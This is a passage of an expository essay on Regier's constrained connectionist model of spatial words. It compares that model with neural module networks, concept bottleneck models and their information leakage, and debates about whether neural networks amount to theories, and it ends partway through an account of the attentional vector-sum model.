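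### Following a question through its modules

*Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2016) describes one of these models, which answers questions about pictures. Each question gets a new network, assembled from a shared set of modules. For "What colour is the bird?", the network combines find[bird], which locates the bird, with describe[colour], which names the colour at that location.

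Before either module runs, a convolutional network trained to recognise objects converts the photograph into a grid in which each position has a list of numbers describing that part of the photograph.

The "find" module combines each list with a learned vector for the word "bird" to calculate a score for that position. It then converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. If there were only three positions, with scores of 3, 1 and 0, the weights would be about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

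The "describe" module uses these weights to average the lists. Suppose one of the numbers measured blueness and was 0.9 at the bird's position and 0.2 and 0.1 at the other two. The average would be about 0.79, close to the bird's value. The module combines the averages with a learned vector for "colour" and gives a probability for each possible answer, such as "blue".

Other questions need more modules. To answer "What cities are in Georgia?", the system uses a database of places instead of a picture. One module focuses on Georgia, another shifts the attention to places in Georgia, and a third finds cities. An "and" module then multiplies the attention weights from the second and third modules, so only places with a high weight in both keep a high weight.

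A standard grammar program produces several possible layouts for each question. The system learns to choose among them by trial and error, favouring layouts that lead to correct answers, while back-propagation trains the modules. The training data contain questions and answers but no layouts.

This system answered 59.4 per cent of questions correctly on a dataset of more than 200,000 photographs. An earlier version that chose layouts by fixed rules scored 58.7 per cent, and a more conventional network with attention scored 58.9 per cent, so the gain was small.

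The modular design had a much larger advantage on questions that require several steps. *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) tested the earlier version on questions about coloured shapes, such as "Is there a red shape above a circle?" That version scored 90.6 per cent, while a conventional network scored 65.3 per cent, barely better than always giving the more common answer. Trained without the longest questions, the modular system still answered 89.7 per cent of them correctly.

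The modules did less well on photographs. On their own they scored 42.7 per cent, less than the 48.8 per cent of a network that read the question without seeing the picture. Many questions have a likely answer that requires no looking, such as "brown" for the colour of a bear. Combining the modules with a network that read the whole question raised the score to 54.8 per cent.

These networks divide the work between designer and training differently from Regier's. Andreas and colleagues fix the kind of input and output each module has, but training determines most of what it computes. They call the modules' labels "a notational convenience" because a module labelled "cat" does not start out as a cat detector. The 2016 "and" module is an exception because it has multiplication built in.

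Neural module networks have little geometry built in. In the shapes experiment, for example, the module for "above" turns one map of attention weights into another using a hidden layer of 32 units. Nothing in its architecture specifies which positions are higher than others, or makes a shift learned in one part of the picture apply elsewhere. Regier's network has both kinds of knowledge built in. The theory built into a neural module network is about how a question breaks down into steps, and its independent motivation comes from the study of grammar and meaning.

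### Pouring scenes and the word "over"

A model of "over", "under", "above" and "below" is closer to Regier's work, because its designers started from experiments on how people use these words. In *Spatial Prepositions and Vague Quantifiers*, Coventry, Cangelosi and colleagues describe earlier findings about pictures of a man holding an umbrella in the rain. People consider "the umbrella is over the man" a better description when the umbrella keeps the rain off, even if its position is the same. Whether the umbrella keeps the rain off has a larger effect on "over" and "under", while its orientation has a larger effect on "above" and "below". Regier's model could not reproduce this difference because its input contains two shapes and no information about what they are for.

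For their own experiments, Coventry and colleagues used scenes in which a container such as a teapot was higher than a plate, dish or bowl. Liquid from the upper container landed in the lower one or missed it, or there was no liquid. Combining these conditions with different positions, directions and lids gave 216 scenes. People rated from 1 to 9 how well each of the four words described a scene.

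The model has three modules. A vision module processes seven frames from each film and represents the positions of objects on a 9-by-12 grid. The second module is an Elman network that learns to predict the next frame, so its hidden units have to encode how the liquid moves. The final module receives these hidden activations and the names of the objects, and rates the four words.

Like Regier, Coventry and colleagues assume mutual exclusivity, so each training example has only one correct word. But words with higher ratings appear more often as the correct one. For example, a word rated 7.12 is presented as correct 28 times, and a word rated 3.96 seven times. The network can therefore learn graded judgements from all-or-nothing examples.

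After training on 195 scenes, the model produced outputs that differed from the human ratings, converted to the same scale, by an average of 0.044. On the other 21 scenes the error was 0.05. The researchers then gave the Elman network only the first three frames and let it generate the rest. The resulting ratings differed by 0.051 from those of people who also had to predict where the liquid would go.

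This is a close fit, but the test scenes were new combinations of familiar objects and positions, and the published figures are for the best simulation. Coventry and colleagues did not compare the model with an undivided network, so the fit does not show that the modules were necessary. Cangelosi, Coventry and colleagues say in *Grounding Language in Perception* that the vision module could not yet separate and identify objects by itself, so they used a different Elman network for each of the three objects.

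Dobnik and Kelleher cite the model as an example of training modules jointly. In the published descriptions, however, the Elman networks have their own task, predicting frames, and their hidden activations serve as input to the language module. The model is therefore a better precedent for the proposal to train modules separately and then join them.

### Captions without geometry

A network can be modular without having a module for the knowledge a task requires. Kelleher and Dobnik (2018), in *What is not where*, make this criticism of the image-captioning networks of the time, which used a convolutional network to encode the photograph and a recurrent network to generate the caption. The networks produced accurate captions with spatial words, such as "A dog is standing on a hardwood floor".

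Kelleher and Dobnik argue that the networks were mostly predicting these words from word statistics. Once a network has recognised a dog and a floor, "on" is a likely word to put between them, wherever the dog is. People can likewise fill in the missing word before "a field" or "a table" without seeing a picture. Word statistics are much less useful for choosing between "left" and "right", because a chair can equally well be on either side of a table.

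The architecture also discards information about position. Convolutional networks often use pooling, in which one unit takes the highest activation from a small group of neighbouring detectors. If the activations are 0, 0.9, 0 and 0, the unit outputs 0.9, whichever of the four detectors produced it. Each pooling layer makes the location less precise.

However, Kelleher and Dobnik acknowledge that the encoding may capture the rough positions of objects, and Andreas and colleagues say that even late convolutional layers preserve spatial information. The architecture is therefore a reason to expect the captions to describe geometry poorly, but it does not prove that they ignore it.

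Ghanimifard and Dobnik, in *Knowing When to Look For What and Where*, tested the criticism on 40,736 images. They used a captioning network that divides its attention between the picture and the text for each word it writes. The average weight on the picture was 0.78 for nouns and 0.62 for prepositions, which supports the claim that prepositions depend less on the picture. Ghanimifard and Dobnik also conclude that the network generates spatial relations more from text than from vision, but this is hard to reconcile with a visual weight above one half. The weights are also an imperfect measure of influence, because a large weight on small activations may have little effect.

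The obvious remedy is to add the missing geometry. In *What Goes Into A Word*, Ghanimifard and Dobnik compared ten versions of a network that described pairs of objects in photographs. Some versions received 11 measurements, including the distance between the objects' centres in each direction and how much the objects overlapped. These measurements resemble the outputs of Regier's structural devices.

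Giving the network the locations of the two objects improved its predictions, and specifying which was the landmark improved them further. The geometric measurements did not significantly affect overall performance. Ghanimifard and Dobnik suggest that this is because the photographs show typical scenes, where the relation is easy to guess from the objects, and because the descriptions rarely use words such as "left" and "right" ("on" appears more than 450,000 times).

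A network can therefore contain a structural device that contributes very little. This problem did not arise with Regier's films. They contained simple shapes, so the network could not guess "above" from the identity of the objects.

### Does a convolution encode a theory?

Dobnik and Kelleher count convolution and attention as evidence that deep learning already uses knowledge of its domains. Regier sets a stricter standard for a structural device, requiring both a known quantity and independent motivation.

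The designer of a convolution builds in the assumption that useful patterns are local and can occur anywhere. Training determines which patterns its detectors respond to, so the convolution does not compute a known quantity before then. The assumption is true of photographs, but Dobnik and Kelleher note that convolutional networks also find patterns of letters in words, so it is a general regularity rather than a theory of images or spelling.

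Pooling makes the more specific assumption that a feature's precise location is irrelevant to classification. Kelleher and Dobnik quote Yann LeCun's 1989 explanation that a network can therefore lose some information about position. The design contains a small theory of what objects are, but not of where they are. The assumption is reasonable for recognising a handwritten digit but wrong for deciding whether a cup is on a table or just above it.

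Attention is more general still. It selects relevant information, but a designer has to supply any geometry separately. For example, a captioning network might give a weight of 0.7 to the region containing a dog and 0.3 to the region containing a cat. The weighted average is the same whether the dog is on the left or the right, unless the numbers describing each region also encode its position.

An experiment with simple shapes supports this distinction. Zhang, Wu and Du (2019), in *Challenge of Spatial Cognition for Deep Learning*, tested whether convolutional networks could learn concepts such as straightness, convexity, and left and right. Ordinary networks failed when the pictures varied superficially, but networks with convolutional detectors designed for the task generalised to pictures unlike those in the training set. Both kinds used convolution, so the difference came from the knowledge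 built into the detectors.

Graf and Emami (2024), in *Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks*, similarly distinguish building in specific concepts from building in the "concept of a concept". One of their examples is a network of logic gates whose exact behaviour is learned. A gate that starts as "cold and rainy" can learn from examples to ignore "rainy". The designer ensures that the network contains something like a rule, but the data determine which rule. Regier's contact detector, by contrast, builds in a specific concept.

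By Regier's standard, then, most deep learning is not constrained connectionism. Dobnik and Kelleher nearly concede this in a shorter paper, *Modular Mechanistic Networks for Computational Modelling of Spatial Descriptions*, which says that designers typically use neural networks as general learning mechanisms, with as little guidance from the architecture as possible. This weakens their claim about current practice but strengthens their argument for changing it.

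### From modules to programs

In 2025 and 2026, researchers were pursuing the idea behind neural module networks mainly by having language models write programs. In ViperGPT, a language model writes a short Python program for each question, and the program calls pretrained vision models. To answer "What colour is the bird?", the program might call one model to find the bird and another to name its colour.

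*Constraint-Anchored Reasoning Traces* (2026) cites neural module networks alongside ViperGPT, and *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) extends the use of programs to visual concepts. *Explain Before You Answer* (2025) surveys the field, which it calls compositional visual reasoning.

ViperGPT combines separately trained modules without changing their weights, as Dobnik and Kelleher proposed, but it joins them with a program instead of the trained layers they wanted. A person can read the program and see the order of the steps. However, the vision models it calls are large networks, and the program does not explain how they recognise a bird or judge whether one object is above another.

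Designers may not need to specify modules. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), as its title indicates, presents modularity as developing in large language models during training. This would weaken the case for building modules in, but emergent modules have no labels, so someone still has to work out what each one does.

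## Does built-in structure make the trained network readable?

The main claimed advantage of constrained connectionism is that built-in parts make the whole network easier to analyse. Regier's structural devices are easy to analyse, since anyone can use the formula for an angle to calculate their output for a new scene. The trained layers, which turn the devices' measurements into words, are harder to analyse.

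### The layers Regier left unanalysed

Two early reviewers of Regier's 1996 book raised this problem. Tabor observes that Regier seems to have assumed that the network at the core of the model could not be analysed. The hidden units and the learning procedure probably affect which words the model can learn, but Regier did not try to find out how. He derived his predictions about the world's languages from the built-in devices.

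Reboul also argues that the meaning of a word must depend on what the trained layers do with the measurements they receive from the devices. The devices supply only measurements, and an angle of 20 degrees from vertical does not by itself mean "above". But the trained layers have "very poor analysability". Reboul finds it slightly disappointing that a model can learn spatial words so well without bringing us closer to defining them, though she does not blame Regier, who never promised definitions.

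She considers whether someone could extract definitions by studying the trained layers. She objects that the definitions would be complete only if the training films covered every kind of scene, but the films contained only convex shapes. This limits what we can learn about English from the network, but we can still analyse how it works.

The best reply to both reviewers is that a small trained layer is much easier to study when the analyst knows what its inputs measure. In Regier's 1991 network for eight English words, each of the seven line units has two weights, and each of the three interior units has five. Another 80 weights connect these ten hidden units to the eight words, which makes 109 weights, not counting thresholds. An analyst can draw all seven lines on a picture of the landmark and see which words depend on each one. If the interior units seem to keep the network from applying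 "outside" to positions inside the landmark, the analyst can remove them and check whether it then does so. If the ten hidden units instead received every pixel of a 30-by-30 picture of each object, they would have 18,000 incoming weights, and the analyst could learn little from any single one.

This reply is weaker for the 1996 model. That model has trained units both before and after the source-path-destination device, so the inputs to the later units are not known quantities. The reply also shows only that an analysis is feasible. Regier's maps of "outside" show the network's answers but not how its hidden units produce them.

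### Concept bottleneck models

The reply assumes that the inputs to the trained layer are labelled correctly. Regier's formulas guarantee this, but in many later networks with labelled parts, it depends on training.

One example is the concept bottleneck model, which has to predict a set of named concepts and then base its answer on those predictions alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes one that grades arthritis from knee X-rays. It predicts ten features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space, and then calculates the grade from these ten numbers. Another model predicts 112 attributes of a photographed bird, such as wing colour, and uses them to choose among 200 species.

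Each concept has its own unit, which *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) compares to a local representation. The units resemble Feldman's, but Feldman's designer also wired the inputs to each unit. Here, people only label the training pictures with the correct concepts, and the network learns to predict them by back-propagation. Koh and colleagues contrast this with the older practice of computing features with handwritten functions, which is close to what Regier did.

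Regier's model also puts its fixed devices before the trained layers, so we know what those layers receive, whereas a concept bottleneck model starts with a large trained network, and we know only what that network's outputs are supposed to mean.

The designer can train the two parts separately or together. Joint training reduces

total error = error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts matter.

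The labels allow a direct test. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken a flaw in the image for a bone spur, she can correct that number, and the grade should improve. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, fixing two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. But in a jointly trained version with a λ of only 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly worse. The second part of that network had learned to rely on something in the concept units that their labels did not describe.

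### What else the concept units carry

Leakage is information in a concept unit beyond what its label describes. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network with two concept units, "is 4" and "is 5", on images that included no 4s or 5s, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". A second network then had to decide whether each digit was odd or even using only the activations of these two units. Half the digits were odd, so without leakage it should have been right 50 per cent of the time, but it was right 69 per cent of the time.

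This was possible because the activations are numbers between 0 and 1, not just "yes" or "no". A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so "is 4" might have an activation of 0.03 for the 9 and 0.001 for the 0. Both mean "no", but the second network can tell them apart. In the experiment, both units' activations correlated strongly with the main way in which the images differed, and that dimension alone was enough to classify 86 per cent of the digits as odd or even.

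Earlier researchers had attributed leakage to joint training, which rewards the first part of a network for passing on any information that helps with the answer. But in the digit experiment, the concept units had finished training before the odd-or-even task began.

Joint training can make the problem worse, especially if a concept is missing. Mahinpei and colleagues generated sets of three independent numbers and trained a concept bottleneck model to decide whether at least two were positive. The model had concept units for the signs of the first two numbers but not the third. They scored networks by the probability of ranking a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. A network given the true signs of the first two numbers scored 0.875, the best possible score from those signs alone, because the answer depends on the third number when the two signs differ. The concept bottleneck model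 scored 0.999, so its two units must have carried information about the third number. Adding a spare unit for the missing concept did not solve the problem, because the unit did not reliably learn it.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe how leakage could occur in an animal classifier. Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, so these two concepts cannot distinguish them. But the first part of the network could give "fur" a slightly higher value than "tail" for cats and do the reverse for dogs. The second part could then tell cats from dogs just by comparing the two values.

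Their results for birds suggest that something similar happens in practice. With λ at 0.01, a jointly trained model identified the species in 82.1 per cent of photographs but got all 112 attributes right in only 0.1 per cent. Koh and colleagues had used the same λ for their bird model and reported an average error of 3.1 per cent per attribute, or three to four wrong attributes per bird. Their separately trained model had a slightly higher average error, 3.4 per cent, yet Havasi and colleagues found that such a model got every attribute right in 48.1 per cent of photographs. The averages are similar because the separately trained model concentrates its errors in about half the photographs, while the jointly trained one makes a few in almost all of them.

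The obvious remedy is to pass on only "yes" or "no" for each concept. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial tasks where the concepts were useless by design, and accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, as it should. Havasi and colleagues also had their network predict the attributes in sequence, using earlier predictions to inform later ones. For example, a network that has predicted fur can rule out scales. This version got all the bird attributes right in 81.4 per cent of photographs and the species right in 81.7 per cent.

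Even yes-or-no concepts can leak information if there are enough of them, since ten of them can divide images into 1,024 groups. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digit images than one might expect.

Leakage was still a problem in late 2026. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists separate training and yes-or-no concepts among the proposed remedies, although the digit experiment had shown that separate training is not enough. It also points to a problem with newer models that get their concept labels from CLIP, a network that matches images with text, instead of from people. These labels are only as reliable as CLIP, which may not recognise what is in an image.

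### When the list of concepts is incomplete

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is desirable, because designers can rarely list every concept a task needs and a network restricted to an incomplete list will often be wrong.

To test this, Espinosa Zarlenga reduced the bird attributes from 112 to 22. A model without leakage identified 47.6 per cent of the birds. Another model, with 500 extra unlabelled units that could carry any useful information, identified 73.3 per cent. It predicted the 22 attributes about as accurately as the first model, and its answers improved when someone corrected those predictions. The improvement depended on an extra training step, in which the model also had to give the right answer after the true attributes replaced its predictions.

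Both models score each species with a weighted sum, so Espinosa Zarlenga could compare the weights directly. According to the reply to Tabor and Reboul, this kind of analysis should be easy. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted units for each species. Two runs of the model without leakage shared 4.5. When the model with leakage was trained without the extra step, the overlap was only 2.0.

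Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that, by the usual measures, the model with leakage is no less interpretable. This is convincing for the 22 labelled units, which kept their roles. But the extra 26 percentage points of accuracy come from units that nobody has interpreted. For a bird that only this model identifies, the list of attributes may leave out the deciding evidence. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial but argues that a model without leakage could not explain more, since it has the same incomplete list.

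### Do modules do what their names say?

Neural module networks, which assemble a separate network for each question, have the same weakness on a larger scale. The designer names the modules, but training usually rewards only the final answer. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020), Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues tested whether the modules are faithful, meaning that they perform the operations they are named for.

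In one visual task, a network decides whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs. For "All the dogs are black", find[dogs] should select every dog, and filter[black] should keep only the black ones. The "count" module then counts each set, and the sentence is true if the two counts are equal. In one example, an ordinary module network correctly answered "false", but its "find" module had missed a dog that was not black. "Find" was doing part of the job of "filter", so a person reading the steps would have misunderstood how the network got its answer.

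Subramanian and colleagues had experts mark the correct output of each module for 536 examples. They then scored the modules by combining how many of the selected objects were correct with how many of the correct objects were selected. The highest achievable score was 0.89, because the modules had to choose from boxes that another network had drawn around objects. The ordinary network scored 0.11, even though the researchers supplied the correct arrangement of modules for every sentence.

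The first of their three changes was to simplify "count". The original version was a flexible network with access to the image, so it could find and filter objects itself and leave the other modules little to learn. One replacement added up the probabilities that "find" or "filter" had assigned to the boxes. It had no weights to train, but it could count a dog twice if two boxes overlapped, and 20 boxes with a probability of 5 per cent each would count as one dog. A second replacement used fewer than 300 trainable weights to ignore overlapping and improbable boxes.

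The second change was to train "find" and "filter" in advance on pictures with the correct objects marked. The third was to hide the rest of the sentence from each module. Modern language networks use context to represent each word, so in "red car" the representation of "car" may already contain "red". A module told to find cars may then find only red ones.

| Version of the network | Faithfulness (maximum 0.89) | Correct answers |
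|---|---|---|
| Flexible "count" | 0.11 | 71.2% |
| "Count" that only adds | 0.28 | 68.4% |
| Small trained "count" | 0.28 | 69.6% |
| Small "count", rest of sentence hidden | 0.33 | 67.3% |
| Small "count", modules trained in advance | 0.36 | 69.6% |
| Small "count" with both changes | 0.47 | 68.7% |

The best version's faithfulness score was about four times the original's but only about half the maximum. Its modules were much more reliable for common objects than for rare ones. The "find" module, for example, scored 0.71 for dogs and 0.05 for safety pins.

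A second task, answering questions about written passages, also showed that modules do each other's work when they can. Some versions included a module that could answer a question directly, without intermediate steps. Removing it made the other modules more faithful. Removing the modules for sorting and comparing made the others less faithful. For a question about the longest touchdown in a football game, for example, "find" then had to pick out the longest one itself instead of finding them all. In both cases, the network answered slightly less well after the removal.

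### Fixed parts and labelled parts

Training cannot change a part that the designer fixes by hand, so that part keeps its meaning. If the designer only labels a part and then trains it, the part will compute whatever reduces the error, which may not match the label.

The computation of Regier's centre-of-mass orientation is fixed, so a value of 20 degrees always means that the line between the centres is 20 degrees from vertical, however the later layers use that number. The label fully describes the number, whereas the label "is 4" leaves out the many other features of the image that affect the unit's activation. Freezing such a unit after training does not help, as the digit experiment showed, because nobody knows exactly what it computes.

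Many parts fall in between. Regier's orientation units have a fixed formula, but training sets their tolerance and sometimes their preferred angle. An analyst can read these two numbers after training and know exactly what they do. Regier's hidden units have no labels, so they cannot mislead anyone the way "find" did, but someone has to work out what they compute.

A fixed module can also make the modules connected to it more faithful. The "count" module can only add, so another part of the network has to find the dogs. But the faithfulness score of 0.28 shows that this effect is weak. The "count" module always adds correctly, but its total is the number of dogs only if "find" has found them.

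Designers can fix part of a network by hand only if they have a formula for what it should compute. They have one for the angle between two shapes, but no good one for recognising a bone spur or a dog. Constrained connectionism is therefore well suited to simple geometric scenes, and later researchers mostly labelled parts of the network and trained them instead.

### Language models built around named concepts

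*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest attempt to build named concepts into a network, a language model with 8 billion parameters called Steerling-8B. The model combines a fixed calculation with trained labels. The team at Guide Labs assembled a library of more than 33,000 concepts, such as sports or a formal tone, and used a smaller model to label over a trillion tokens (words and parts of words) of training text with them.

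Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden words and can fill in several at once, whereas most language models predict one word after another. Most of it is a large trained network that represents each position in a text as a long list of numbers, h. Just before the model chooses a word, a concept module divides this list into three parts:

h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

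The known concepts are those in the library. The unknown concepts are far more numerous and have no names, and the residual is whatever remains. The score for each candidate word is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so it splits into the same three parts. For example, a score of 6 might consist of 2.5 from known concepts, 3 from unknown concepts and 0.5 from the residual. The part from known concepts splits further into an exact amount for each concept.

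This division is exact because the residual is defined as h minus the other two parts, so the three contributions would still add up to 6 if every concept had the wrong name. The design guarantees this sum but not the concepts' meanings, which depend on training. Madsen and colleagues similarly distinguish causal faithfulness, which means correctly predicting what will happen if someone changes a concept's activation, from semantic faithfulness, which means that the concept's name is accurate. They class leakage as a failure of semantic faithfulness. For example, a concept called "sports" might also carry information about gender, but the model would still calculate its effect on the output correctly.

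The evidence on names is encouraging but indirect. People rated how well different names fitted lists of words characteristic of each concept. The library's names scored 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people scored 3.50, and two sets of deliberately wrong names scored 2.72 and 2.08. These ratings test the library, not the trained model. To check the model, the team used another language model to judge whether the words that a concept makes more likely match its name. This check should catch a wrongly named concept, but it could easily miss one that carries a little extra information.

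Madsen and colleagues report that models trained with more computation predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual. They do not claim that people can understand the whole model. The concept module contains 4 per cent of the model's parameters, and the other 96 per cent include the layers that determine which concepts are active.

Other designs put concepts deeper inside the network. *Concept Layers* (2025) describes a way to insert them at any layer of an existing language model. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) places concept units at several layers but learns the concepts during training, so it needs no library. These units start without names, so an analyst has to work out what they mean after training, as with Regier's hidden units.

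## Do the constraints explain anything, or only restate assumptions?

A network can be easy to analyse and still explain nothing. If a designer builds angle detectors into a network and then finds that it uses angles to learn "above", the finding may only restate what the designer built in. Regier took this risk to avoid the excessive flexibility of unconstrained networks.

### Networks that fit too much

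Massaro raised the problem of flexibility in 1988 and again in 1991. *Connectionist Models of Speech Perception* calls networks with hidden units "superpowerful" because, with enough of these units, they can fit many patterns of results, including patterns that do not occur in experiments. If a network would have fitted the results whichever of two opposing theories was true, its success does not support either theory.

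Massaro would test only networks that could fail, so he chose one without hidden units. Six native Mandarin speakers listened to 49 syllables. The vowel varied in seven steps from the one in "see" to the same vowel with rounded lips, and the pitch varied in seven steps from falling-rising to falling. For each syllable, the listeners chose among four words, one for each combination of the two vowels and two pitch patterns. The network added the evidence from vowel and pitch, whereas Massaro's own model multiplied it.

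In a simplified example, a sound has a perfectly rounded vowel and a perfectly falling pitch. Of four possible words, one matches both features, two match one, and the last matches neither. Adding the matches gives totals of 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the correct word gets only half the total support. Multiplying them gives 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the correct word gets all of it. The network that added could not predict that listeners would choose any word more than half the time, and it fitted their choices very badly.

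Massaro admits that this refuted only a very restricted kind of network. But the restriction made the refutation possible, and Regier's structural devices are meant to make a network with hidden units refutable too. On their own, the devices restrict the network rather little. Its trained layers could still combine angles and inclusion to represent a bizarre word that means "either directly to the left of the landmark or inside it". The devices firmly rule out only distinctions that depend on information they do not record, so Regier had to look for predictions among those distinctions.

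### Is the network the theory?

McCloskey (1991), in *Networks and Theories*, argues that networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories, though they may help researchers develop theories. McCloskey compares them to animal models, which scientists study to learn about people.

Green argues in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* that there is usually no specific reason for including a particular hidden unit in a network, because the network would probably perform just as well without it. A conventional model of grammar, by contrast, might include a rule that attaches nouns to noun phrases because the output would be ungrammatical without that rule. Green imagines a historian who simulates political revolutions with a network of 72 hidden units. Even if every prediction is right, the historian has learned very little about revolutions unless someone can interpret those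 units.

Regier's devices pass this test. Map comparison, for example, has the specific job of detecting contact and inclusion. The hidden units don't pass, at least until someone analyses them. Green's remedy is to treat units as literal neurons and use only principles known to be true of neurons. Regier's network would fail this stricter test, as would nearly all the others. For example, a typical unit excites some units and inhibits others, which few neurons in the mammalian brain do.

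Seidenberg (1993), in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory*, answers the critics by distinguishing two uses of networks. A network can implement an existing theory, or it can apply a small set of principles that hold in many domains. Seidenberg argues that the second use contributes to theories that explain rather than merely describe. Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, quotes Seidenberg's requirement that the concepts in an explanatory theory be "independently motivated rather than task- or phenomenon-specific".

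This is almost the same requirement as Regier's, but Seidenberg finds the motivation in principles of learning and representation that apply to many tasks, while Regier finds it in the visual system. By Seidenberg's standard, a detector for contact between two shapes may look too specific to explain much, but a specific claim has the advantage of being easier to refute.

Goldsmith adds that theories are put forward by scientists, not networks, so the theory need not be visible in the units. Researchers can treat a network as an experimental subject and vary its design to find out which features matter. David Plaut and Tim Shallice did this with a model of deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people confuse both words that look alike and words with related meanings. The pattern of errors hardly changed when they varied the architecture, the training procedure and the task definition.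 In every version, word meanings had become attractors, which are stable patterns of activity that the network settles into from similar starting points. Attractors could therefore explain the errors, and the other design choices were incidental.

### Two predictions about the world's languages

Regier's 1996 book makes two main predictions about spatial words. Both concern closed sets of words such as prepositions.

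The first is that no language has two such words for events that differ only in the order of what happens along the path. The source-path-destination device discards this order. If people represent events the same way, no language should have one preposition for touching the top of a rectangle before its side and another for touching the side first.

Tabor objects that this prediction follows trivially from the encoding, as Regier himself notes, so nobody needs to train a network to derive it. The prediction can still be tested, because a single language with such a pair of words would refute it. But the test would be of the assumption about source, path and destination. To explain why such words are absent, Regier would also need to explain why the assumption holds for prepositions. People can see, remember and describe in a sentence which side a circle touched first, so the limit cannot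 lie in perception alone.

The second prediction is that a language with a word for "through" or "out of" must also have a word for "in", meaning either being inside or moving inside. The model can learn "through" only if one of its units already recognises containment. According to Regier, the model learns to recognise only spatial features present at the end of some training event. It therefore learns containment from films that end with the circle inside, which are the films a word for "in" describes.

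Tabor thinks this prediction also comes from the encoding, and suggests a way the model could violate it. A network's weights are random before training, so one hidden unit might happen to have its highest activation whenever the trajector is inside the landmark. If this network then learned a language with "through" but no "in", training would probably preserve the useful unit, and the network would learn "through" anyway.

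Such luck is very unlikely, as Tabor accepts. But the example shows that the prediction holds only with some probability, which depends on the hidden units and the learning procedure. Regier could have estimated that probability by training many networks on a language without "in" and counting how many learned "through". This would have been the equivalent of Plaut and Shallice's experiment. It might also have revealed limits on learnable languages that nobody had deliberately built in, which would be much better evidence that the network contributes to the explanation.

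Reboul points out that if children understand containment before they learn to talk, they do not need the word "in" to recognise it, and the dependency between the two words disappears. The second prediction may therefore result from the model's lack of non-linguistic concepts. Even if every language fitted the prediction, a simpler explanation would be that people have more reason to talk about things being in other things than about things passing through them.

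### A language the model cannot learn

Regier wanted a model that could turn out to be wrong, and he identified a case where it is. Reboul reports that he describes the model as false because it cannot learn the spatial terms of Guugu Yimithirr, which use compass directions. Suppose a film shows a circle to the right of a square. The circle is to the east if the top of the picture is north, but to the west if the top is south. Nothing in the film indicates which way is north, so no amount of training could teach the model which word to use.

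Regier calls a failure shallow if a minor change to the model would correct it, and profound otherwise. He classes this failure as shallow and moderately informative. Adding a compass direction to the input would probably correct it, much as a simple extra signal had allowed the model to learn words that depend on the speaker's point of view.

The classification is reasonable, but it makes the model harder to refute. If a designer can add a new input for every language the model can't handle, the model will eventually fit every language, and Massaro's objection will apply to it. Requiring independent motivation for each new input limits such repairs. There is some support for adding an input in this case, since many mammals have neurons that respond to the direction the head is pointing.

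*The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022) defends repairs of this kind in modern neural networks that model the brain. It follows the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that scientists protect a core of assumptions and adjust the hypotheses around it. When planets strayed from the paths Newton's laws predicted, for example, astronomers looked for an unseen planet before they gave up the laws. Lakatos added that a research programme must keep making new predictions, and some must come true. By this standard, adding a compass to Regier's model is legitimate, but the change gains support only if the revised model also predicts something that did not prompt the revision.

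Guugu Yimithirr also raises a question about Regier's central hypothesis that perception limits how languages divide space. Speaking a language with compass terms may instead affect how people perceive space. People do tend to solve non-verbal spatial problems using the kind of directions most common in their language.

Carstensen reports in *Précis of Universals and variation in language and thought* that toddlers and other primates share a default way of representing directions, but English-speaking adults use a different one, which matches English. If English merely hides the default, preventing adults from using language during a task should bring it back, but in an experiment it did not. Carstensen concludes that either language does not cause the difference or learning a language changes spatial thinking in a way that is hard to reverse. The second possibility would be a problem for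 Regier, because some spatial abilities that a designer built in as universal might be products of a particular language.

### Replacing a structural device

A structural device can amount to a real claim, and the best evidence is that Regier later found one to be wrong. In the 1996 model, judgments of "above" depended partly on the proximal and centre-of-mass orientations. Regier and Carlson tested this combination against a new account, the attentional vector-sum model, which is a formula with no hidden units.

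The model assumes that a person judging whether a trajector is above a landmark attends most closely to one point on the top of the landmark. This focus is directly below the trajector, or as near to that position as the landmark allows. Attention to any other point i of the landmark decreases with its distance d<sub>i</sub> from the focus:

a<sub>i</sub> = exp(−d<sub>i</sub> / λσ)

Here σ is the distance from the focus to the trajector, and λ is a number chosen to fit the data. Next, the model draws a vector v<sub>i</sub> from every point of the landmark to the trajector, multiplies each vector by the attention its starting point receives, and adds them up:

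direction = Σ a<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub>

The predicted rating for "above" falls linearly as this direction tilts away from the vertical. The model then multiplies this rating by a height term, which is low when the trajector is below the top of the landmark.

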